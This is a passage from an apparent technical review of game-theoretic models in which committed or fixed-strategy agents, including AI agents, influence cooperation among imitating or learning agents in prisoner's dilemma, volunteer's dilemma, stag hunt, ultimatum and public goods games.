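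Hubs have an advantage largely because each agent's payoffs are added up across its games. A cooperating hub plays more games than its neighbours, so its total is high and they copy it. When Cardillo and Masuda divided each agent's total by its number of neighbours, most of the difference between networks disappeared. A well-connected AI agent would therefore have this influence only if others judged it by its total payoff, not its payoff per interaction.

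Zhang reports in *Effects of stubborn players and noise on the evolution of cooperation* that unconditional ("stubborn") cooperators can inhibit cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma on a grid. They prevent clusters of cooperators from expanding, although a little noise in how players copy strategies offsets this effect. One likely reason is that a defector next to a stubborn cooperator can always gain by exploiting it, which helps the defector resist a neighbouring cluster.

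### How long cooperation takes to win

Since committed cooperators always win eventually in a finite population, *Evolutionary dynamics in finite populations with zealots* asks how long this takes.

For N ordinary agents, the expected number of updates grows in one of two ways. In the fast case, it is proportional to N ln N, so 1,000 agents need about 15 times as many updates as 100. In the slow case, it grows roughly as √N × exp(γN), where γ is positive and falls as the share of committed agents rises. In the prisoner's dilemma, Masuda's condition, T = 1 + y/w, again separates the two cases.

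If T = 1.5, w = 1 and y = 0.1 (well short of the 0.5 needed), the formula gives γ = 0.18. Adding ten ordinary agents and one committed agent then makes the wait for full cooperation about six times longer. With a few hundred agents, full cooperation is still certain in theory, but the wait is so long that it will never happen in practice. Instead, the share of ordinary agents who cooperate will hover around 20%, as in the infinite model.

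In coordination games, adoption of the committed strategy can stall in a similar way and then rise quickly. In an example with 200 ordinary agents and 40 committed ones, two agents earn 1 if they choose the same strategy and 0 otherwise. The share of ordinary agents using the committed strategy soon reaches about 10% and stays near there for a long time. Once chance carries it past about 20%, the rest follow quickly. An operator who saw adoption stuck at 10% couldn't tell from that alone whether the committed agents had failed or the population hadn't yet reached the tipping point.

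### Why conditional rules work where unconditional ones fail

The donation game is a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating costs c and gives the partner a benefit b. Against an ordinary partner, cooperating lowers an agent's payoff by c whatever the partner does. The same is true against an unconditional cooperator, who gives b to everyone. A conditional cooperator gives b only to those who cooperate, so cooperating with one brings a net gain of b − c. If conditional cooperators make up a share α of the population, cooperating changes an agent's average payoff by

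αb − c

Cooperators earn more than defectors once α exceeds c/b. Above that threshold, stronger selection speeds up the spread of cooperation instead of preventing it, because agents that copy the highest earner are then copying a cooperator.

*Impact of Committed Minorities* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2023) simulated committed agents in a repeated game. Ordinary agents could always cooperate, always defect or use a conditional strategy, and they copied only agents who earned more. Committed agents who always cooperate are of little use under that rule, because defectors earn more than they do in a mixed population. But when about 9% of the population was committed to tit-for-tat, the share of ordinary agents who always cooperated rose from zero to 100%. The game used b = 1.1 and c = 0.1, so c/b was 9.1%.

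The 9% is low because c was very small relative to b. If c were half of b, the required share would be 50%, and the committed agents would no longer be a minority. Hubs can reduce the share needed. On a scale-free network with b = 1.8 and c = 0.8, He and colleagues saw cooperation rise substantially with only 6% of agents committed, although c/b was 44%.

They also tested committed extortioners, which cooperate just enough to make cooperation worthwhile for the partner while keeping a larger share of the gains. With an extortion factor of 1.5, a cooperator earns 0.69 per round against an extortioner, who earns 1.03, while a defector earns nothing. The smaller reward for cooperating raises the predicted threshold to 12.7%, close to the 12.5% in the simulation. The ordinary agents cooperate, but part of what they gain goes to the extortioners. At higher extortion factors, ordinary agents copy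 the extortioners instead, and in a mixed population the critical mass disappears.

*Outlearning Extortioners by Fair-minded Unbending Strategies* (Chen and Fu, 2022) cites experiments in which people often refused to cooperate with extortioners because they cared about fairness, even when refusing left them worse off. A committed policy that relies on partners accepting unfair terms is therefore riskier than tit-for-tat, at least when the partners are people.

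### Samaritan and discriminatory AI agents

*Discriminatory or Samaritan* compares its unconditional Samaritan agents with its conditional discriminatory ones in a population of simulated humans who imitate under the Fermi rule. In an infinite population playing the donation game, Samaritan agents bring about full cooperation once their share of the population exceeds

1 − exp(−βc)

The article also gives a simplified threshold that falls as β rises. This contradicts its own simulations, but its general formula reduces to the expression above. The discriminatory threshold is c/b. The table compares the thresholds for b = 2 and c = 1.

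| β | Samaritan agents needed | Discriminatory agents needed |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1 | 10% | 50% |
| 1 | 63% | 50% |
| 5 | 99% | 50% |

Some humans still cooperate when Samaritan agents are below their threshold, but cooperation dies out when discriminatory agents are below theirs, which is c/b. Raising the benefit b lowers only the discriminatory threshold, which falls to 20% at b = 5. The same reversal appears in simulations with 100 humans, where Samaritan agents do better under weak selection and discriminatory agents do better under strong selection.

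Samaritan and discriminatory agents affect different terms of the rate equation. Samaritan agents add cooperators for others to copy. A discriminatory agent defects against defectors, so they see no cooperation to copy. It affects only the payoffs, and therefore can't start cooperation in a population that has none. *Stochastic dynamics of the prisoner's dilemma with cooperation facilitators* (Mobilia, 2012) studied a similar agent that raises the fitness of cooperators and leaves that of defectors unchanged. Ordinary agents don't copy these facilitators either, so cooperation can die out despite them. Adding a few unconditional cooperators to a group of conditional ones would prevent this, because the unconditional cooperators would maintain a little cooperation for the conditional ones to reward.

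The published version, *Emergence of cooperation in the one-shot Prisoner's dilemma* (2024), adds that cooperation rises when humans can tell who is an AI and disregard how well it performs. Under the rate equation with β = 10 and c = 0.5, a hundred committed Samaritan agents normally keep fewer than one ordinary agent cooperating. If the ordinary agents ignore the AIs' earnings, they copy an AI half the time they look at one, and the same hundred keep about 50 cooperating.

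A discriminatory agent also has to recognise cooperators, and the main analysis assumes that it always does. If it misjudges its partner with probability e, it refuses some cooperators and helps some defectors, and the threshold rises from c/b to c/(b(1 − 2e)). With b = 5, c = 1 and a 20% error rate, the share of these agents needed rises from 20% to 33%. At a 50% error rate, their help no longer favours cooperators, so no share of these agents is enough. Such errors could be common on a platform where agents can shed a bad record by registering again.

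### Fairness in mixed populations

In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers to split a sum of money, and a receiver accepts or rejects the offer. If the receiver rejects it, both get nothing. *Evolution of fairness in hybrid populations with specialised AI agents* simulates 100 humans in each role. Proposers offer either half or a tenth of the money. Receivers are either lenient or strict, and strict receivers reject anything below half.

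Committed AI proposers that always offer half fail under strong selection. They offer strict and lenient receivers the same amount, so humans have no reason to be strict. Human proposers facing lenient receivers therefore still earn more by offering a tenth. Committed strict receivers do better because they make low offers less profitable. Discriminatory proposers, which offer half only to strict receivers, reward humans for being strict.

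At β = 100, the article reports that about 58 strict AI receivers, or about eight discriminatory AI proposers, are enough for fairness in both roles. The figure of 58 looks doubtful because, with 58 strict AI receivers and every human receiver lenient, a low offer still earns 0.57 on average, against 0.50 for a fair one. Under the article's formula, a single fair proposer's strategy then has about a 1 in 10^299 chance of spreading to all 100 humans. With 57 strict AI receivers, the chance is about 1 in 10^315, and standard double-precision arithmetic can't hold numbers above about 10^308. The threshold may therefore come from this numerical limit and not from the model. Even if the threshold is right, fairness would take far too long to spread for the result to matter.

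The payoffs alone support the same ranking. If every human starts out unfair, 80 strict receivers are needed for a fair offer to earn as much as a low one, but only 25 discriminatory proposers are needed for strictness to earn as much as leniency. Results with discriminatory proposers depend more on the exact payoffs. Full fairness was nearly certain in about half of the settings tested with them, compared with about 88% for the unconditional agents, though many of those settings combined AI proposers with AI receivers. Discriminatory proposers also know every receiver's threshold in advance, which a real negotiating agent would have to infer.

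### When too many conditional agents hinder cooperation

On a grid, adding more conditional agents doesn't always increase cooperation. He and colleagues studied a case with b = 1.2 and an extortion factor of 1.5. Without committed agents, cooperation died out. With 5% of the grid committed to extortion, clusters of cooperators survived, and with 30% the clusters spread until no defectors remained. Above 30%, cooperation fell again. In games where helping required little enough sacrifice for cooperation to survive without committed agents, cooperation began to decline when about 38% of the grid was committed, whether to tit-for-tat or to extortion.

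He and colleagues attribute the decline to isolation. On a grid, strategies spread only between neighbours, and committed agents never change, so when they are densely scattered they cut some ordinary agents off from the nearest cooperators. The 38% is close to the roughly 41% at which randomly placed obstacles break a large square grid into separate islands. This kind of isolation cannot happen in a well-mixed population.

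Part of the decline may also come from how the model scores tit-for-tat. He and colleagues treat it as extortion with a factor of 1, and their payoff table gives two tit-for-tat players nothing when they meet, as if neither ever cooperated. Under the usual rule, both would cooperate from the first round, and an isolated pocket of them would do no harm. The measure of cooperation also leaves out ordinary agents who have adopted tit-for-tat.

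Committed agents can also upset conditional cooperation that ordinary agents would sustain by themselves. In *Observations on Cooperation*, Heller and Mohlin (2017) studied strangers who play a prisoner's dilemma after seeing a few of each other's past actions. Adding a small fraction of committed agents destabilised the mechanisms for cooperation that earlier theories had proposed, although Heller and Mohlin found a combination of strategies that survives. A reputation system that works among adaptive agents may therefore need redesigning before anyone adds agents that never adapt.

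## Mathematical models of tasks that need a minimum number of volunteers

When a task needs a fixed number of volunteers, as each rescue in the evacuation did, each committed agent reduces the number needed from the ordinary agents. Solving the volunteer's dilemma shows when the ordinary agents respond by volunteering more and when they volunteer less.

One example is a group of five whose composition stays fixed. Every member gains b = 1 if the good is supplied, and each volunteer loses c = 0.2 whether or not enough others volunteer. The ordinary agents decide at the same time, know how many members are committed, and adjust until volunteering and standing by give the same payoff.

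An ordinary agent's choice matters only if the group is exactly one volunteer short without it. Peña and colleagues call the chance of this the pivot probability, a term from the study of voting. If the task needs k volunteers, ordinary agents are indifferent when

b × probability that exactly k − 1 others volunteer = c

With these numbers, the pivot probability must equal 0.2.

### When one volunteer is enough

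If k = 1 and nobody is committed, an agent is pivotal when none of the other four volunteers, as in the 2020 evacuation model. Writing p for the probability that each ordinary agent volunteers, the condition is

(1 − p)^4 = 0.2

so p = 0.33. The group gets the good unless all five stand by, which gives a success rate of 1 − 0.67^5, or 87%.

With one committed volunteer, the group always gets the good. The four ordinary agents can't change that outcome by volunteering, so they all stop. This complete crowding out leaves no one worse off. The ordinary agents' average payoff rises from 0.8 to 1, and the committed agent gets 0.8, the same as its average payoff would have been as an ordinary agent.

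The operator of a committed agent may still mind, because competing agents now earn more. In *The Volunteer's Dilemma in Finite Populations*, Konrad and Morath compared strategies in pairs and found that the one less likely to volunteer has the advantage. A firm that judges its agents against a rival's would see a loss of 0.2 per task, even though commitment has not reduced its own agents' earnings.

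In the model, a committed volunteer is more valuable in larger groups because those groups are otherwise more likely to have no volunteer. With these numbers, though, that risk stays below 20% however large the group. *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma* found that, in the laboratory, each person volunteered less often in larger groups, as the model predicts. But contrary to the model, larger groups ended up without a volunteer less often than smaller ones. Adding random variation to people's choices could explain the difference. A large group of people may therefore need a committed volunteer less than the model suggests.

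### When the task needs two

If k = 2 and nobody is committed, an agent is pivotal when exactly one of the other four volunteers. Any of the four could be that one, so the condition becomes

4p(1 − p)^3 = 0.2

This has two solutions, p = 0.06 and p = 0.55. If the agents volunteer less than 6% of the time, a volunteer will probably be alone and waste its effort, so volunteering dies out. Between 6% and 55%, volunteering has a higher expected payoff than standing by, so it becomes more common. Above 55%, the group has enough volunteers so often that volunteering declines. The group therefore ends up either with no volunteers or with each agent volunteering 55% of the time, in which case the group succeeds 87% of the time. *Shared rewarding overcomes defection traps in generalized volunteer's dilemmas* calls the state with no volunteers a defection trap.

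Now make one of the five agents committed. The four ordinary agents need to supply only one more volunteer, and each is pivotal when the other three stand by:

(1 − p)^3 = 0.2

With one committed agent, the ordinary agents no longer get stuck with none of them volunteering, because any one of them can then complete the task by volunteering. But each ordinary agent volunteers only 42% of the time, and the group succeeds 88% of the time. With two committed agents, the group always succeeds and the other three agents stop volunteering.

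| Volunteers needed | Committed agents | Each ordinary agent volunteers | Group gets the good | Ordinary agent's payoff | Committed agent's payoff |
|---:|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | None | 33% | 87% | 0.80 | – |
| 1 | One | 0% | 100% | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 2 | None, starting below 6% | 0% | 0% | 0.00 | – |
| 2 | None, starting above 6% | 55% | 87% | 0.76 | – |
| 2 | One | 42% | 88% | 0.80 | 0.68 |
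| 2 | Two | 0% | 100% | 1.00 | 0.80 |

A single committed agent raises the success rate from zero to 88% in a group that starts in the trap, but adds only about one percentage point in a group that already volunteers 55% of the time. In the second case, the committed agent also ends up worse off than before. Adding a second committed agent raises the payoff of both to 0.80, so an operator willing to commit one agent may do better by committing two.

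Two committed agents guarantee the good, but the group then depends on them, so two are worse than one if the operator plans to withdraw them later. Suppose ordinary agents replace the committed ones and start out behaving like the rest of the group. If the operator withdraws one committed agent, each agent at first volunteers 42% of the time, well above the tipping point, and the rate climbs to 55%. If the operator withdraws two, nobody volunteers, and the group is in the trap.

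### Harder tasks and larger groups

When three volunteers are needed out of five, one committed agent lowers the tipping point from 24% to 8% but doesn't remove the trap. The ordinary agents can then escape the trap from a lower initial rate of volunteering, but their rate in the better outcome falls from 76% to 69%. Two committed agents remove the trap and lower that rate to 55%. The success rate in the better outcome stays at about 91% throughout, because the ordinary agents volunteer less, which almost exactly cancels the committed agents' help.

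In general, k − 1 committed agents remove the trap, and k of them leave the ordinary agents with no reason to volunteer.

If c is high enough, the trap is the only stable outcome without committed agents. When a group of five needs two volunteers, the pivot probability peaks at 0.42, when agents volunteer 25% of the time. If c is above 0.42, volunteering leaves an agent worse off on average, whatever the starting point. (*Shared rewarding* gives the critical ratio of c to b as (k − 1)/(N − 1), which would be 0.25 here. That expression is the rate of volunteering at the peak, and the article seems to give it by mistake in place of the peak probability.) Committed agents make the largest difference in this range. At c = 0.5, adding one committed agent leads each of the others to volunteer 21% of the time, and the group goes from certain failure to 60% success.

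Some tasks need nearly everyone to volunteer. Peña and colleagues describe a hacker who scans an organisation for entry points that employees have left open, and who attacks only if he finds more than a certain number. The organisation is safe if no more than a few people shirk, so a larger organisation needs more people to follow the rules. They proved that if volunteering reduces a person's payoff by a small enough amount, the rate of volunteering in the better outcome approaches 100% as the group grows, but the range of starting rates that lead to that outcome shrinks to zero.

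If the group can tolerate two shirkers and c = 0.2, the tipping point is 24% in a group of five and about 83% in a group of twenty. Removing the trap in the larger group would take 17 committed agents, so no minority could do it. For this kind of task, a few committed agents can help only if most of the ordinary ones already volunteer.

### Rewarding volunteers instead

A platform could spend the same money on a reward. In *Shared rewarding*, volunteers split a fixed pool. Once the pool exceeds c, a lone volunteer profits even if the task fails, so a state with no volunteers is no longer stable.

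For a task that needs two volunteers out of five agents, a pool of 0.21 leaves one stable outcome, in which each agent volunteers 62% of the time and the group succeeds 93% of the time. A single committed agent costs its operator about the same, 0.2 per task, but it lowers the others' volunteering rate to 42%, and the group succeeds 88% of the time. A platform that can verify who volunteered may therefore do better with the pool than with a committed agent. A firm that doesn't control the platform's payments can still commit its own agents, and two of them would guarantee success at a cost of 0.4 per task.

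### When agents can see who has volunteered

Much of the failure in these examples comes from agents deciding at the same time, so that sometimes too few volunteer and sometimes too many. In *Evolution in Teams*, Myatt and Wallace (2003) let agents revise their choices one at a time after seeing what everyone else is doing. An agent joins if the team is exactly one short and leaves if the team can manage without it. Once the team has exactly as many members as it needs, no agent has a reason to change.

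When the team is one member short, whether it forms depends on who revises first. An outsider would join and complete the team, while a contributor would quit and the team would dissolve. If two of five agents are needed and one already contributes, the team forms with probability 80%, because four of the five agents are outsiders. If four are needed and three contribute, the probability is only 40%.

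If the existing contributors are committed, they don't quit, and the team always forms. Committed volunteers had the same advantage in the evacuation. They still crowd out ordinary members, but gradually, each replacing one ordinary member until the team is full. An agent platform could get some of this benefit just by showing which agents have already claimed a task.

### Committed agents in every group or scattered at random

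Assuming that each group's composition is fixed overstates how well committed agents would guarantee the good if groups formed at random. Suppose one agent in five is committed across a very large population, and ordinary agents know this share but not who is in their own group. When the task needs one volunteer, ordinary agents reduce their volunteering rate from 33% to 16%. The rate across all agents, including the committed ones, therefore stays at 33%, and the success rate stays at 87%.

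The same number of committed agents would raise the success rate to 100% if each group had exactly one. Random assignment wastes some of them, since a third of the groups get none and about a quarter get two or more. An operator that wants to guarantee the good should therefore control which groups its agents join.

Committed agents are better at starting cooperation when they are scattered. For a task that needs two volunteers, scattered committed agents remove the trap once they make up more than 6% of the population, whereas the fixed groups needed one committed agent each, or 20% of the population. Ordinary agents respond to the average chance of finding a partner, so they start to volunteer even in groups without a committed agent.

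Huang, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Decision-Making with Will for Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, call this one-for-one replacement "neutral substitution". It matches the crowding out in the snowdrift game under strong selection, where all the ordinary agents defect once committed cooperators outnumber the cooperators the population would have had without them.

In a stag hunt with some randomness in agents' choices, Huang and colleagues found that committed cooperators help even when there are too few to remove the tipping point. The population eventually drifts past the tipping point by chance, and the expected wait grows exponentially with the size of the barrier, which is the payoff disadvantage of cooperating summed over the distance to the tipping point. Their formula also applies to the trap in the two-volunteer task. If 3% of agents are committed, half the share needed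 to remove the trap, the barrier shrinks by about three quarters. A barrier that would have made the wait 1,000 times longer then makes it only about five times longer.

### Stag hunts with many players

In a multiplayer stag hunt, a group gets nothing unless enough of its members cooperate. *Zealots lower coordination barriers but undermine cooperation in multiplayer games* (Dong, Guo and colleagues, 2026) studies these games in populations where anyone can meet anyone. A minority of committed cooperators made it easier for cooperation to start but reduced the level at which it settled. In a volunteer's dilemma where a task needs three volunteers from a group of five, one committed agent also lowers both the tipping point and the rate of volunteering in the better outcome.

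Without committed cooperators, an infinite population in these games either always ends in defection or can settle at defection or some level of cooperation, depending on where it starts. Dong and colleagues found that committed cooperators can create two further outcomes, full cooperation and a stable mix of cooperators and defectors. The mix can arise with the scattered volunteers, for example. When they make up more than 6% of the population, it can't get stuck in defection, but the ordinary agents still have no reason to raise the total share of cooperators above 55%.

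In finite populations, the trade largely persisted as the population became very large. In smaller populations, committed cooperators either made little difference or consistently increased cooperation. That is encouraging for a platform with a modest number of agents, but crowding out could still happen there. In the fixed group of five, the ordinary agents stopped volunteering completely because they responded exactly to their payoffs and knew who was committed. A less precise response to payoffs would weaken the effect, as in the snowdrift game.

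Huang and colleagues also simulated a stag hunt in which ordinary agents plan ahead. Hunters move around a 20-by-20 grid with three stags and twenty hares, and each can catch one animal per episode. Any hunter can catch a hare, which is worth 1. Catching a stag requires a minimum number of hunters in the same place, and each of them receives 5 if exactly that number take part. Ordinary hunters infer what the others are chasing from their movements, then choose the target with the highest expected reward. Committed hunters always head for a stag.

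The effect on the group's payoff depended on how many hunters a stag required:

- Two hunters: committed hunters lowered the payoff, because ordinary ones already coordinated well and could change targets when necessary.
- Three or four: a few committed hunters helped, but too many reduced the payoff.
- Five or six: every increase in committed hunters helped, and the gains were largest.
- Seven or more: a few made no difference, and the payoff improved only above a critical mass.

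This supports the idea that committed agents are most useful for tasks that ordinary agents can't quite coordinate by themselves. It also shows a drawback that the volunteer equations don't include. A committed hunter may keep chasing a stag that others are about to catch, while an ordinary one would switch to something else.

Committing for part of an episode often worked better than committing throughout. In episodes of ten steps, when a stag required between three and seven hunters, groups did best if everyone committed to stags for about the first half and then adapted. A temporary commitment gives the other agents time to work out where to go, and the committed agents can then respond to what happens. In the optimised mixed groups, the most committed hunters usually earned less than the least committed ones, so the group gained partly by leaving its most committed members worse off.

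### Public goods on a grid

In a public goods game, each contributor pays 1, and the group multiplies the total by r and divides it equally among all members, so a contribution has value even if only one agent contributes. In *Zealous cooperation does not always promote cooperation in public goods games*, Wang and Sun placed agents in a spatial network and made some of them permanent contributors. A moderate share of these committed agents reduced cooperation, and only a large share increased it.

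Cooperators on a grid usually survive by forming clusters, whose members benefit from one another's contributions. Committed cooperators can stop these clusters from spreading, as on Zhang's grid. Wang and Sun found that this happens when committed cooperators are scattered at medium density, because each one raises the payoffs of the defectors around it.

Adding a committed cooperator can stop a cluster of cooperators from spreading. In the usual version of the game, each agent belongs to five groups, one centred on itself and one on each of its four neighbours. If cooperators fill one half of a large grid and defectors the other half, with r = 2.4, a cooperator on the border earns 3.64 and the defector facing it earns 3.36. The defector will therefore tend to copy the cooperator, and the cluster will advance. If a committed cooperator is placed directly behind that defector, the border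 cooperator's payoff rises to 4.12, but the defector's rises to 4.32, because the defector shares two groups with the committed agent and the border cooperator shares only one. The defector now earns more, so the cluster stalls at that point.

The harm was greater when agents followed payoffs more closely. It was smaller when committed cooperators were less productive, because their neighbours then gained less from exploiting them. In the example, halving the committed agent's contribution lowers the defector's payoff to 3.84 and the border cooperator's to 3.88, so the cluster can advance again. An operator might therefore do less harm with agents that contribute a little than with ones that contribute as much as they can. Zhang attributed more of the harm on a grid to committed cooperators than to committed defectors.

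In populations without spatial structure, Wang and Sun found that committed cooperators always promoted cooperation. The apparent conflict with Dong and colleagues' result comes from a difference between the games. In a public goods game of the kind Wang and Sun used, an agent in a group of five loses 1 − r/5 by contributing, however many others contribute. Committed agents don't change that loss, so they can influence others only if others copy them. When a task needs a minimum number of volunteers, committed agents can also make other contributions unnecessary by helping to meet the minimum. The risk of crowding out therefore depends on whether extra contributions still have value once the committed agents have made theirs.

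### Which agent ends up volunteering

In the models so far, volunteering takes every agent the same effort. In practice, one agent may already have the right files open while another would have to load them, so it matters who does the work.

If only one volunteer is needed, the group can settle on any of its members. Once one agent is volunteering, the others have no reason to join and the volunteer has no reason to stop. Myatt and Wallace (2008), in *An evolutionary analysis of the volunteer's dilemma*, asked which of these arrangements lasts longest when agents revise their choices with some random variation. An agent that finds volunteering more burdensome than others do can still end up doing the work because it is more reliable.

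*Evolution in Teams* offers a possible explanation. In its model, an agent's cost and benefit vary randomly around their averages each time it reconsiders, and it quits if the cost exceeds the benefit. Suppose a lower-cost agent's net gain from supplying the good averages 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.4, while a higher-cost agent's averages 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.2. The lower-cost agent will quit about 2.3% of the times it reconsiders, and the higher-cost agent about 0.13%.

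A committed agent is the extreme case because it never quits. It will therefore end up as the volunteer however much the work reduces its payoff, and the others will leave the work to it. Suppose a job benefits a committed agent and an ordinary agent by 1 each, but doing it reduces the committed agent's payoff by 0.4 and would reduce the ordinary agent's by only 0.1. Their combined payoff is 1.6 if the committed agent does the job and 1.9 if the ordinary agent does it.

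Whether this counts as a loss depends on what would have happened otherwise. If both agents were ordinary and played the mixed equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing how often it volunteers, the higher-cost agent would volunteer 90% of the time and the lower-cost agent 60%. Each agent's rate has to leave the other indifferent between volunteering and not, and a lower-cost agent is indifferent only if its partner volunteers more often. Their combined payoff would be 1.5, so committing even the higher-cost agent is an improvement. But if the lower-cost agent was already volunteering every time, the committed agent would displace it and waste 0.3 per task for as long as it stayed.

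Groups can't be relied on to find the member who would lose least by volunteering. In *Asymmetric Volunteer's Dilemma Game*, Kawagoe, Matsubae and colleagues tested Diekmann's conjecture that this player is more likely to volunteer when their volunteering is also the safer outcome for players unsure of each other's choices. Their theory and experiment showed that this doesn't necessarily happen.

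An operator could instead program an agent to volunteer only if nobody else has done so by a deadline. This is still a fixed policy, and it gives an agent that could do the job with fewer resources a chance to volunteer first. But an ordinary agent that knows about the fallback has a reason to go first only if it would lose more by waiting than by doing the job.

High-cost agents can also disrupt a team when they don't normally volunteer. In *Evolution in Teams*, adding one "bad apple" with a high average cost to the pool of potential members could destabilise a team that had been working well. For example, random variation may lead the high-cost agent to join for a while. A regular member then sees that the team has one contributor too many and leaves. When the high-cost agent drops out again, the team is one short, and another member may quit before anyone fills the gap. A committed member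 would have stayed throughout, but it couldn't have stopped the ordinary members from leaving.

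## Simulations in which agents learn from their own rewards

An agent that learns from its own rewards does not copy other agents. A committed agent can influence such a learner only by changing the rewards the learner gets for its actions, so the thresholds from the imitation models may not apply.

### Unconditional cooperators

Suppose a share q of a learner's partners cooperate, whether or not they are committed. In the two-player games with R = 1 and P = 0, cooperating instead of defecting changes the learner's average payoff by

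q(1 − T) + (1 − q)S

In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, a learner earns less by cooperating than by defecting, whatever its partners do. With T = 1.5 and S = −0.2, cooperating earns it 0.20 less per round than defecting when all its partners defect. The difference grows to 0.23 if a tenth of them are committed cooperators, and to 0.50 if all of them are. Adding unconditional cooperators therefore only increases the learner's incentive to defect.

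In a stag hunt with T = 0.5 and S = −0.5, the expression becomes

0.5q − 0.5(1 − q) = q − 0.5

If all the ordinary agents start out defecting, q is the share of partners who are committed, and cooperation earns more than defection only once that share exceeds half. If learners explore by trying a random action 10% of the time, they cooperate by accident in 5% of rounds, and the threshold falls to 47%. With the same payoffs, the threshold in the imitation model was only 29% at β = 10 and 7% at β = 1.

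| Share of partners who cooperate | Prisoner's dilemma (T = 1.5, S = −0.2) | Stag hunt (T = 0.5, S = −0.5) | Snowdrift (T = 1.5, S = 0.5) |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | −0.20 | −0.50 | +0.50 |
| 10% | −0.23 | −0.40 | +0.40 |
| 50% | −0.35 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 90% | −0.47 | +0.40 | −0.40 |

The table gives the learner's gain from cooperating. In the snowdrift game, that gain shrinks as committed cooperators join, which is crowding out again.

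The stag hunt threshold applies to a learner's own partners, not to the whole population, so a single well-placed agent can meet it. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, trained groups of learners in which some agents also valued their partners' rewards. These prosocial agents still learn, so they aren't strictly committed, but they lean towards cooperation much as committed agents do. In a pair, one prosocial agent worked almost as well as two. In a star network, where four agents each played only with a fifth at the centre, making the central agent prosocial had a large effect. In a group of five where everyone played everyone, even several prosocial agents might not help.

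The calculation above suggests why. Each outer agent's only partner is the central agent, but in the fully connected group any one agent is only a quarter of another agent's partners. In Peysakhovich and Lerer's version of the game, hunting together earns 2 and playing safe earns 1. A learner therefore needs to expect cooperation from half its partners if hunting alone earns 0, and from three quarters of them if it earns −2.

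They also tested a "weak-link" game, in which the lowest effort in the group determines everyone's benefit. Prosocial agents had little effect there either. If one member of a group of five works as hard as possible and the rest do nothing, a second member who starts working lowers its own reward without raising the minimum. The same is true of each further member until only one idle member is left.

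The oldest simulations of committed (or fixed-strategy) agents among learners come from research on norm emergence, which asks how a population settles on a convention. *Hierarchical Heuristic Learning towards Efficient Norm Emergence* (2018) credits Sen and Airiau with the first such study and describes later attempts to place fixed-strategy agents at well-connected points in a network. In some of these, a small number of "influencer agents" steered a population to a high-quality convention. *Learning to Reach Agreement in a Continuous Ultimatum Game* (2014) also introduced fixed-strategy agents, as "good examples" for learners dividing a sum of money. These studies support using committed agents to steer a population towards a particular convention. However, a convention is much easier to spread than cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma, because conventions are usually coordination games,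 in which nobody gains by exploiting a partner who has already adopted the convention.

### Partners who respond to defection

*The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) states the general result that a no-regret learner converges to the best response if its partner repeats the same policy in every round. Such a learner's average payoff ends up no worse than that of the best single action in hindsight. An operator who wants cooperation should therefore commit an agent to a policy against which cooperation is the best response. In a prisoner's dilemma, cooperation is never the best response to a single repeated move. It is the best response to tit-for-tat, but only if the learner can connect its move in one round with its partner's move in the next.

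Some learners can't connect their own defection to the retaliation that follows. Suppose a learner with T = 1.5 cooperates for ten rounds with a tit-for-tat partner and earns 10. Had it defected against the same ten moves, it would have earned 15. A standard no-regret learner makes this comparison, which ignores that the partner would have retaliated. Since defection always looks better in hindsight, a learner that judges single rounds this way ends up defecting even against tit-for-tat. Q-learning can avoid the mistake if the agent observes the previous round and gives weight to future rewards. According to the survey, algorithms can't learn tit-for-tat at all unless their inputs include the last round of play.

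Anastassacos and Musolesi (2018), in *Learning through probing*, trained two Q-learners in a prisoner's dilemma where mutual cooperation earns each player 3, mutual defection earns each 1, a lone defector earns 5 and a lone cooperator earns 0. Each match lasted 20 rounds against a randomly chosen partner. On their own, the two Q-learners learned to defect. Their rewards rose significantly when one tit-for-tat agent joined. With two tit-for-tat agents, both learners cooperated consistently, with each other as well as with the tit-for-tat agents.

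The payoffs explain most of this. Over 20 rounds against tit-for-tat, constant cooperation earns 60 and constant defection earns 24. Against a partner who always defects, constant cooperation earns nothing and constant defection earns 20. Constant cooperation therefore earns more than constant defection when over 36% of a learner's partners play tit-for-tat and the rest always defect. In this experiment, even a single tit-for-tat agent made up half of each learner's partners. A learner that discovers tit-for-tat earns 60 against tit-for-tat and 19 against a defector, so it outperforms constant defection when only about 3% of its partners play tit-for-tat. A small committed minority could thus be enough to sustain cooperation among learners that find a conditional rule, but not among those that consider only constant cooperation and constant defection.

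The choice of conditional rule matters too. A "Punisher" agent did not produce cooperation between the learners. It responds to a defection with a run of defections, whose length depends on how often its partner has defected before. Anastassacos and Musolesi attribute the failure to the Punisher's inconsistency and to the other learner exploring at the same time. Exploring agents defect often at first, so they probably also provoke long punishments during which returning to cooperation earns them nothing. Tit-for-tat, by contrast, rewards a return to cooperation one round later.

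A fixed agent can also do harm. When the group included a "Sneaky" agent, which defects after three cooperative moves in a row, one learner became partly cooperative and the other exploited it. Adding two tit-for-tat agents reduced the defection but didn't fully stop the exploitation.

### Q-learners beside tit-for-tat players on a grid

The grid experiment in *Catalytic evolution of cooperation in a population with behavioural bimodality* tested the same idea with 10,000 players. The dilemma was mild, with T = 1.1 and S = −0.1. Q-learners by themselves cooperated about 29% of the time. When half the players used tit-for-tat, cooperation across the whole grid rose to 86%. Q-learners with one tit-for-tat neighbour preferred cooperation in some situations, and those with two preferred it in every situation.

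A short calculation gives nearly the same threshold. Each player makes one move against all four neighbours, so cooperating loses a Q-learner 0.1 four times, or 0.4. A tit-for-tat player copies the last move of one neighbour picked at random, so each one has a 25% chance of responding to the Q-learner's move. Its cooperation is worth 1.1 to the learner, which discounts the next round by γ = 0.9. The expected return from each tit-for-tat neighbour is therefore

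0.25 × 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.25

It takes two such neighbours to offset the 0.4, or three if γ is 0.5. At T = 1.3 and S = −0.3, even four wouldn't quite be enough. The calculation leaves out later effects, such as other tit-for-tat players copying the cooperation and passing it back. These effects may explain why even one neighbour had some influence.

Giving Q-learners "one or two neighbours" who play tit-for-tat also takes more committed agents than it sounds. If positions are random and a quarter of the grid plays tit-for-tat, only 26% of Q-learners have two or more such neighbours, and this falls to 5% if a tenth of the grid does. An operator with few committed agents would do better to place them in pairs around particular learners than to scatter them.

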